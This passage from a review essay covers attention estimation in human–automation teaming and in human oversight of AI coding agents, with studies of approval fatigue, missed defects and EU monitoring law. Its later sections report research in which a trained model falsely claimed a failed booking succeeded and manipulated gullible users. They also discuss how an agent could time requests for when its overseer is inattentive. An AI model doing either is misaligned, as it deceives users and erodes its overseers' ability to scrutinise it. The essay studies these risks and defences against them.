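The lower workload is unsurprising because the controller removed some of the work. The experiment compared the controller only with a system that passed on every request at once. A third condition, in which the system held back the same number of requests at random, would have shown whether choosing the right moments helped. A fourth, in which the controller used performance alone, would have shown whether the heart signal was needed. Singh and colleagues also built the five-minute blocks into the controller's model, which gave it information about workload that would not be available in real use.

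A later experiment did include a random policy. In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues, 2024), 26 people played a ten-minute game in which a robot puts out forest fires. The person also had to repair and refill a leaking water pool. The controller decided whether the person or the automation drove the robot, and whether alarms were on. It used heart signals, eye movements and the person's actions to estimate the probability that the team was performing well, and switched the robot to automatic when that probability fell too low.

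| Controller | Mean fires put out | Median | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.9 | 20 | 4 |
| Learned without a belief | 22.7 | 22.5 | 6 |
| Learned with a belief | 23.4 | 24 | 14 |
| Always automatic, with alarms | 25.6 | 27 | 9 |

The controller with a belief did significantly better than the random one, but random switching is a poor baseline because it may disrupt the person's work. The controller with a belief did not differ significantly from the one learned without a belief, which left the robot in manual mode throughout and so never adapted to anyone.

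Always leaving the robot on automatic produced the highest mean and median scores, and participants found it the least demanding and the smoothest to work with. Angelotti and colleagues leave this option out of their main comparison, arguing that it gave people an easier task and that operators in critical missions need to stay vigilant and in control. That may be a good reason to keep people involved, but the game's score did not measure vigilance. If the aim is to put out fires, an adaptive controller should at least match the better of the two fixed modes.

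The belief-based controller may have helped the weakest teams. Its lowest score was 14, compared with 9 for the fully automatic mode and 6 for the fully manual mode. But each of these figures comes from a single mission, and the study had only 26 participants.

The measurements also varied in ways that would make such a controller hard to use. Heart-rate variability was among the most important inputs, and the researchers adjusted it for each person's resting level. One participant's resting level was up to eight times higher before one mission than before another. The classifiers' errors differed between the people who supplied the original data and those who took part in the test.

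A controller can form useful beliefs about a person without body sensors. In *Balancing the Mental Load* (2026), van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel recruited 120 people for an online game that involved remembering a sequence of coloured wires. After each attempt, a controller chose how many wires to give the player next. It based its belief about the player's memory capacity only on whether their answers were right. The rewards penalised asking for too much five times as heavily as asking for too little.

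People made fewer errors with this controller than with a simple rule that added a wire after each success and removed one after two failures in a row. Part of the advantage is probably because the simple rule keeps pushing people towards their limit, which makes failures likely. The task tested memory, so we can learn little from it about whether someone is watching a road.

Van Sinttruije and colleagues then refitted their model to data from participants, expecting better results. The refitted version did not perform significantly better than the original, whose probabilities came from published theories of memory, fatigue and stress. A designer with little data on drivers might therefore do reasonably well with plausible starting values, as long as they test the resulting policy on people.

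## People overseeing AI agents

People also share control with software agents when they work at a computer. An agent built on a language model can take an instruction such as "fix the login page" and then read files, write code and run commands for minutes or hours. The person who gave the instruction is responsible for the result. They can approve each action before it happens, interrupt the agent while it runs, or review the finished work.

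The best figures concern Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, the agent by default asked for approval before every command and file change. Some people supervise several agents at once. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to, so each gets only part of his attention.

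People change how they supervise as they gain experience. An Anthropic study of people who signed up after 19 September 2025, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20 percent of sessions run without approving individual actions, and this share also rose with experience. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. But experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. Each turn would then offer more chances to interrupt, and the higher interruption rate would not mean that they watch more closely.

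### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the difference may not be a trend. Other developers do not seem to have published comparable figures.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine. The rate alone cannot show how carefully users review requests. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, and every reviewer wrongly refuses one safe request in a hundred. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the harmful requests approves 98.1 percent of all requests, while one who catches only 30 percent approves 98.7 percent. Telling these two reviewers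 apart by their approval rates would take well over a thousand requests, even if we knew exactly how many requests were harmful.

The figure also leaves out prompts that people have turned off. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

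Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they can be selective. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while there is little to disagree with in a command to list files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gives better evidence, from interviews and a survey of software practitioners, that some approvals are careless. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time, and skipping review when they were in a hurry. A tool that treated each approval as a sign of trust, and asked less often as a result, would be relying partly on approvals that users gave without careful review.

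*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so users could not judge the request even if they read it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

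### A dangerous command among the routine ones

A planted error gives better evidence than an approval rate, because the researchers know which request the person should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed.

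Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, which decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

That fall looks like a vigilance decrement, but Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. No tester's own files were at risk. Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused safe commands, which matters here as much as it does for airport screeners.

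The overall catch rate of 13.6 percent also has more than one explanation. Perhaps about 15 percent of testers were attentive and caught 90 percent of the dangerous commands, while the others caught none. Or everyone may have read the prompt, but only 13.6 percent recognised the danger. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous, which makes the second explanation less likely, but the company is also making a case for its own product.

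In August 2026, the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Claude Code may still prompt the user when the check blocks an action, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The remaining prompts should be much more likely to matter, which may stop users from learning to ignore them. But users will have followed less of the work by the time a prompt appears.

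Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In an earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

### Activity without scrutiny

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review an agent's finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several recalled accepting plausible output and realising only later that they had not checked it. One participant described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mainly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

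In the laboratory, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that the automatic checks flagged, and in two it made a silent mistake that passed the checks. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

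Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had been doing something to check the code, as the following counts show.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
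| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly.)

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero. In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence of this kind but did not realise what it meant.

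Participants fixed the defect in 39 percent of all tasks and in 43 percent of those where they made any extra check, which suggests that an extra check is very weak evidence of effective review. They fixed it in 65 percent of tasks where the check addressed a risk in the requirements, compared with 6 percent of the others. However, the researchers classified the participants' messages and tests by hand. Monitoring software would have to judge whether a check was relevant without knowing where the defect was.

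Simple measures of activity could make attentive people look inattentive. When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking while not typing. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they found the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though repairing the code probably accounts for part of the difference.

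Eye tracking helped little in distinguishing success from failure, and heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not help. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect made fewer eye movements per minute. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, some of the eye-tracking differences disappeared, and one reversed.

A visible mistake may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it is right, the effect of a failure fades quickly, much as the effect of a question did in the car game.

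Showing participants their results may have helped for longer. They saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second, though practice could also explain the improvement. They made extra checks as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Their confidence hardly changed.

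### Reviewing AI output as a job

People who review AI output as a regular duty may have trouble knowing what to look for or caring about the result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people experienced in grading, in four groups of three. Each group oversaw an AI system that had graded student answers, then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

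The participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the system's. They worked hard at their old task of grading instead of looking for where the system was likely to be wrong. One psychologist said they went back to "old habits of grading exams" because of how the answers were laid out. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored, tired or useless.

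They tried to direct attention to fewer cases. All four groups sorted or grouped the answers, for instance to highlight unusual ones. Two groups left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because such buttons encourage people to grade everything. The workshops did not measure how many of the system's errors people found, so it is unclear whether these designs would help people find more of them.

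*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a longer study of people doing such work in practice. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings over three months, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

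The tutors found the work repetitive. After some weeks, one said they no longer wanted to read the conversations. In the first workshop, seven of the eight were unsure whether their comments had any effect. The comments had not in fact changed the assistant by then, and the researchers used them to change it only once, later in the study. Some tutors also felt the task was not really part of their job.

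In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered and still wanted a clearer standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same behaviour a problem in one chat and the opposite in another.

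The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so it cannot show that boredom made their reviews worse. But it does suggest why attention might decline in ways that reminders from the interface would not fix. A tutor who believes that nobody acts on the comments has little reason to read closely.

### Estimating whether a reviewer is attentive

The model of a driver's hidden attentional state also fits a reviewer. In place of gaze and steering, the system has signals like these.

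| Signal | What it might indicate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a request | Careful reading | The person may have left the desk, or may be slow because they found an error and are fixing it |
| Files and logs opened | Which evidence the person has looked at | Someone can open a file without reading it |
| Questions asked | Whether the person is looking for a particular weakness | A request to "check this" hands the judgement back to the agent |
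| Planted errors caught | Whether the person notices a known mistake | The person may be attentive but lack the expertise to see it |

Planted errors are the most direct test, as with the false threats that airport software inserts into X-ray images. Suppose that the system's belief that a reviewer is attentive is 0.80. An attentive reviewer catches 90 percent of planted errors, and an inattentive one catches 30 percent. These are invented figures, and the 30 percent is generous compared with what Anthropic's testers managed. If the reviewer misses one planted error, the new belief is

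(0.1 × 0.80) / (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36.

If the reviewer instead catches three in a row, it is

(0.9³ × 0.80) / (0.9³ × 0.80 + 0.3³ × 0.20) ≈ 0.99.

A missed error is stronger evidence that a reviewer is inattentive than a caught error is that the reviewer is attentive. Inattentive reviewers are seven times as likely as attentive ones to miss an error, while attentive reviewers are three times as likely as inattentive ones to catch one.

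The figure of 0.99 assumes that the reviewer's attention stays the same throughout. If the system plants one error in every 50 approvals, three catches take 150 approvals, which could take several days at dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Suppose that at each approval an attentive reviewer has a 0.5 percent chance of losing attention, and an inattentive one has a 2 percent chance of regaining it. Without any evidence, the estimated probability that the reviewer is attentive settles at 0.80.

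In this version, three catches 50 approvals apart raise the belief only to about 0.94. By the time the next planted error is due, the belief has fallen back to 0.84, and nearly everything the system learned from the earlier catches is out of date.

Planting errors more often would give more recent evidence of whether the reviewer is paying attention, but it would also take more of their time and make them expect more errors than the agent makes. The system could save planted errors for when it is most uncertain about the reviewer's attention. It could also combine them with the other signals, so that a run of very fast approvals lowers its estimate of the reviewer's attention before the next test.

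The planted errors must also be neither too easy nor too hard to catch. In the Python experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Suppose an error is so obscure that attentive reviewers catch it 15 percent of the time and inattentive ones 5 percent. A miss then lowers the estimated probability that the reviewer is attentive only from 0.80 to 0.78. A designer would need to try each error on people known to be paying attention before using it as a test.

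Some tasks have no clear errors to plant. The statistics tutors disagreed about what counted as a good answer from the assistant, so a tutor who let a planted answer through might have been inattentive or might have thought it acceptable. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in the organisation has to set the standard for a good answer, and that interface design cannot supply it.

### Where driving is a poor guide

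A driver must usually respond within seconds, but an agent that has asked for permission can wait, so response time has to be interpreted differently. In the car game, a quick correct answer was a sign of attention, but a quick approval of an agent's request may mean that the request was simple or that the person didn't read it. A slow approval may come from a careful reader or from someone who was watching YouTube while the agent worked, as one interviewed user described. The system would need an estimate of how long the request takes to read before it could infer much about attention from the delay.

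There may also be no single moment at which the person is needed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors behind 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. At the median, the error entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a further 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. A language model did the tracing, so the exact figures are uncertain, although the researchers compared many of its results with earlier human labels.

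In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for some information. It renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else, and spends the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer might have stopped it at the renaming. Paying attention only later would not have made up for missing that step, because there was little left to approve and someone who looked only at the latest step would have seen an agent waiting for an answer.

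Expertise matters more in reviewing than in recognising a stop sign. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent, and advanced ones 57 percent, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who used them less. A prompt to pay attention would have done little for one participant, who said they had understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they ran the tests and accepted it.

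A system that estimates only attention would therefore confuse inattention with a lack of knowledge, and the two have different remedies. An inattentive expert may need a break or fewer requests, while an attentive beginner needs an explanation or someone else to review the work. The model could include understanding as a second hidden quantity and estimate it from how reviewers respond to different kinds of planted errors. If a reviewer catches obvious errors but misses technical ones throughout the day, the more likely cause is a lack of knowledge. Catching both kinds in the morning and neither in the afternoon more likely reflects a change in attention.

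A person supervising several agents may ignore one because they are examining another, whereas a driver who looks away from the road is usually not doing the job. The system would need to estimate the person's attention to each agent, and drawing more attention to one would often reduce attention to the others. A prompt from one agent could distract the person from a more dangerous request by another, so software that handles each agent separately would probably prompt too often.

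### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Among other things, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. High-risk uses include hiring and grading students, but an ordinary coding agent would not usually count.

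The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Awareness may not change behaviour much. Participants in the Python experiment knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and still handed in most of the silent defects. This isn't a direct test of Article 14, because the warning was about the checks, not the participants' own habits. But one person interviewed beforehand knew that they accepted output without evaluating it, and called this "more of a discipline problem".

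*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, gives a broader list of what oversight needs. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task with three preconditions. The relevant information must be available, the overseer must be able to notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take.

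The studies of agents include each kind of failure. A prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py" leaves out the information the person needs. A tester on the fiftieth prompt may overlook a dangerous command in plain view. Some Python programmers produced evidence of a defect but misread it. The statistics tutors could comment on the assistant's behaviour but hardly ever saw it change. An estimate of attention is mainly useful when the person overlooks something in plain view.

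Gaube and colleagues also warn that organisations can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting AI output quickly. They turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The template helped them find such gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether filling the gaps would lead overseers to catch more errors.

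## Privacy, manipulation and who should hold the estimate

A car can use an estimate of its driver's attention to ask for help at a better moment. An employer could use the same estimate to discipline the driver, and an AI agent could use such an estimate to get a request approved. A system meant to raise attention may also learn to produce the signs of attention instead.

### Rewarding the signs of attention

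Suppose a car earns a point for every quick answer and can ask the driver either to press "OK" or to name the colour of the last road sign. As in the earlier example, the car estimates a probability of 0.645 that the driver is attentive. The first three rows below are invented.

| | Press "OK" | Name the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive drivers who answer quickly | 95% | 80% |
| Inattentive drivers who answer quickly | 85% | 40% |
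| Inattentive drivers whom the question wakes | 10% | 60% |
| Expected quick answers | 92% | 74% |
| Drivers attentive afterwards | 68% | 86% |

The car will learn to ask for "OK", although the other question leaves many more drivers attentive.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of objectives that a system can meet by changing the person. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates each theory −100, but once the theories have converted him, he rates each further one +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them comes out ahead from the third step, so it converts him against his original wishes.

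Forbidding influence on attention, though an obvious remedy, would rule out every prompt that works, because Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. They point out that influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. It is also the main purpose of a prompt that gets a driver to look up.

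They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whether the person's original, current, final or some other judgement counts, and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious one allows influence only if the person would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind they could be in. In several of their examples, only doing nothing meets this test. A prompt shortly before a hand-off might pass, because a driver absorbed in a film also wants to avoid a crash, but a prompt every minute on an empty road probably would not.

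Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system overuses it. A car scored only on the next hand-off would similarly ignore habituation. But planning further ahead gives a system more ways to influence people. A car scored over months on answers to its prompts might learn that it scores best with drivers who have come to depend on them.

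Experiments with language models show that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often it happens in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation. It says there is limited evidence on how much various factors will add to models' ability to manipulate.

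### A robot that makes people more helpful

In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a POMDP much like the ones for attention, except that the hidden state is a person's willingness to help. A person and a robot collect tokens in an online game. Either can get trapped in a room, and the other can stop collecting to free them. The robot can also flash its room to draw the person's attention when it needs help. Its reward rises with its estimate of the person's willingness to help and is reduced by a penalty for its own actions.

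The team fitted the model to data from 540 people. People the robot had helped had about ten times the odds of helping it (odds ratio 10.42, 95 percent confidence interval 5.09 to 21.32). The paper describes them as 10.42 times more likely to help, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Someone with a 50 percent chance of helping the robot would have about a 91 percent chance if it had helped them first. Directing people's attention had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.74, p = 0.077).

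In a second study with 100 people, the learned policy got help about 17 percentage points more often than a robot that never helped or signalled. It got help 8 points more often than a robot that always did both, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29), and the two had practically the same team scores.

Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that they observed people's behaviour, not their motives. People may have returned a favour without becoming more willing to help in general. The robot would earn its reward either way, because the reward depends on the robot's own estimate. In this game, at least, being useful was the effective way for the robot to raise that estimate.

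Designers can best answer the objection by rewarding a result that is hard to fake with a prompt, such as how soon a driver notices a hazard or how well they take control. Feng also recommends examining false predictions of readiness alongside average accuracy. Real hazards are too rare to supply much of this evidence, so most of it would have to come from simulators and test tracks.

### When the system gains from inattention

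A car's control system is usually designed to avoid crashes, which the driver also wants. But an AI agent's training may give it a goal that its overseer does not share, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks gets more reward when people approve its requests. If the agent also has an estimate of its overseer's attention, it could time its requests for when they would get the least scrutiny. Training could favour this behaviour even if no one intended it.

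Williams and colleagues provide indirect evidence. In one version of their experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users were gullible. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while treating almost everyone else appropriately. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but removed little of the manipulation. Filtering the training data with another model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the model exploited gullibility, which the descriptions hinted at, the result does not show that agents time their requests to moments of inattention.

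The reply to this objection is that protecting people requires the same information. A system that cannot detect when its overseer is inattentive has no basis for delaying a risky request until they are ready. But a prompt does not always reveal its purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells someone to stand up, which it may do because their vital signs suggest a health risk or mainly because an insurer requires it. According to the paper, current frameworks do not reliably distinguish support from manipulation. It therefore matters who holds the estimate and what they are allowed to do with it.

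| Option | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | The agent cannot read the estimate | The agent may infer attention from replies, and the monitor's owner may have interests too |
| Disclosure to the person | The person can object or correct errors | An inattentive person may not notice |
| Limits on use | A low estimate cannot lead to less scrutiny | Someone has to check that the system obeys |

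A separate monitor would hold the estimate and decide when each request reaches the overseer. The agent would submit a request and wait, which is usually acceptable for software but not for a car that needs an answer in two seconds.

Several proposals rely on disclosure. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, would require organisations to tell users when a system's output is meant to influence them, and to prevent personalisation that exploits their vulnerabilities. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) examines whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter it, as measured by changes in users' beliefs. Disclosure is less suited to attention estimates, because inattentive people may miss a warning about their inattention. It may be more useful afterwards, when a driver could point out that their sunglasses had caused the camera to make an error.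 Regular users might also learn to pass the monitor's checks without paying attention, as Tesla drivers did with the steering wheel.

A rule could allow a low attention estimate to delay a request or send it to a second reviewer, but never to reduce the checks on it. If the estimate were wrong, the usual result would be a needless delay.

Checking compliance conflicts with privacy. Zahedi and colleagues list audit logs among the safeguards for a robot that influences people, along with transparency, consent, an opt-out and no more influence than necessary, but they did not test any of these. To check whether an agent's requests tend to arrive when the person is inattentive, an auditor needs to know how attentive the person was then. A separate monitor could keep only two running averages of the person's attention, one for when requests arrive and one for all other times, and delete the individual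 readings. A large gap between the averages would justify an investigation, although the explanation could be innocent, such as more requests late in the day.

For AI agents, a separate monitor with a one-way limit therefore looks stronger than disclosure alone, because disclosure depends on the person paying attention, which is in doubt.

### What a car may store

Monitoring attention is also surveillance, even if nobody misuses the result. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) already requires a form of it in motor vehicles, which must have one system that warns drowsy drivers and another that warns distracted drivers. The EU justifies the drowsiness system with an estimate that fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25 percent of its road crashes.

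Article 6(3) of the regulation allows both systems to continuously record and retain only the data they need for their purpose, within a closed loop. No third party may have access to the data at any time, and the systems must delete it immediately after processing. The European Union's technical rules also require the drowsiness system to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. The distraction system may use a cabin camera, but the European Union's rules forbid it to identify the person.

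These rules suit the probability models in one respect, because a POMDP needs only its current belief and the latest observation to calculate the next belief, so the car can delete each image after using it. Immediate deletion makes it harder to learn a driver's usual response time over many trips, and in a shared car the distraction system is not allowed to use a face to tell whose profile applies. Manufacturers would probably have to fit their models to data from volunteers.

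Deletion also removes evidence that investigators may need after a crash. In Tempe, investigators could establish where the operator was looking because a camera had recorded her. The European regulation requires a separate crash recorder, which drivers cannot switch off. It stores speed, braking and the activation of safety systems around the time of a collision, but nothing that identifies the vehicle or its owner. National authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis.

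Article 6(3) names only the two warning systems. The regulation separately defines a monitor that checks whether a driver is available to take over from an automated vehicle. General data protection law still applies to this monitor, but the strict deletion rule may not.

### Fatigue, attention and emotion at work

People who drive or review AI output for a living have an additional protection. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on it two days later.

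Under the guidelines, fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. An employer may therefore use AI to detect a professional driver's fatigue and suggest a break without relying on the safety exception.

It is less clear whether the ban covers attention. The Act does not include attention in its examples of emotions, but the Commission's background discussion lists monitoring learners' attention and employees' boredom as uses of emotion recognition. Detecting a visible movement does not count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a camera that records a lorry driver looking away for three seconds, but it may cover software that concludes that the driver is bored.

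The guidelines also cover intentions inferred from biometric data, so they could affect a system like DeepTake, which uses eye movements and pulse to predict whether a driver intends to take over. The safety exception might well permit such a system in a lorry, but the Commission wants the exception read narrowly. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that the exception does not cover general wellbeing, so AI that detects burnout or depression at work remains prohibited.

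The ban covers virtual workplaces and binds employers as well as suppliers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. It could affect people who review an AI agent's work. The law firm CMS says the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. But HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, an article in a human resources magazine, reports that the ban does cover inferring them from keystrokes. Measuring how long a reviewer spends on a request seems legally safer than analysing how they type. It is also less clear that preventing a software error would count as a safety reason.

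The ban covers only work and education, so it does not protect a private driver. The Act classifies emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk and imposes duties that include transparency.

### What people would accept

The best reply to the surveillance objection is that people may willingly accept monitoring that protects them, particularly if the data never leave the car. The survey by Pant and colleagues offers some support. Of 56 people, 45 (80 percent) wanted attention questions if these helped them when it mattered, and 49 (88 percent) wanted the car to keep them in the loop when it was uncertain about its surroundings.

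With 56 respondents, the first figure has a margin of sampling error of about 10 percentage points. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, and people who do online tasks for pay may mind extra questions less than most drivers do. The survey cannot show how many people would still want the questions after a month, or how many false alarms they would tolerate. People who agree to answer questions may not agree to a camera, or to an insurer seeing the results.

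People's behaviour can differ from their stated preferences. Feng cites a study in which passengers negotiated with an automated car. Passengers could rate the car favourably and still try to get around its refusal to speed. Similarly, most Claude Code users had at some point turned off at least some of the prompts meant to keep them in control.

Consent is also harder to interpret at work. The Commission justifies the emotion ban partly by the unequal position of workers and students, who may be unable to refuse. A survey about a car that people might buy for themselves is weak evidence about a lorry driver whose employer chooses the monitor and receives its reports. A better test would be to give people a working system for several months, let them switch it off without penalty, and vary who can see the estimate.
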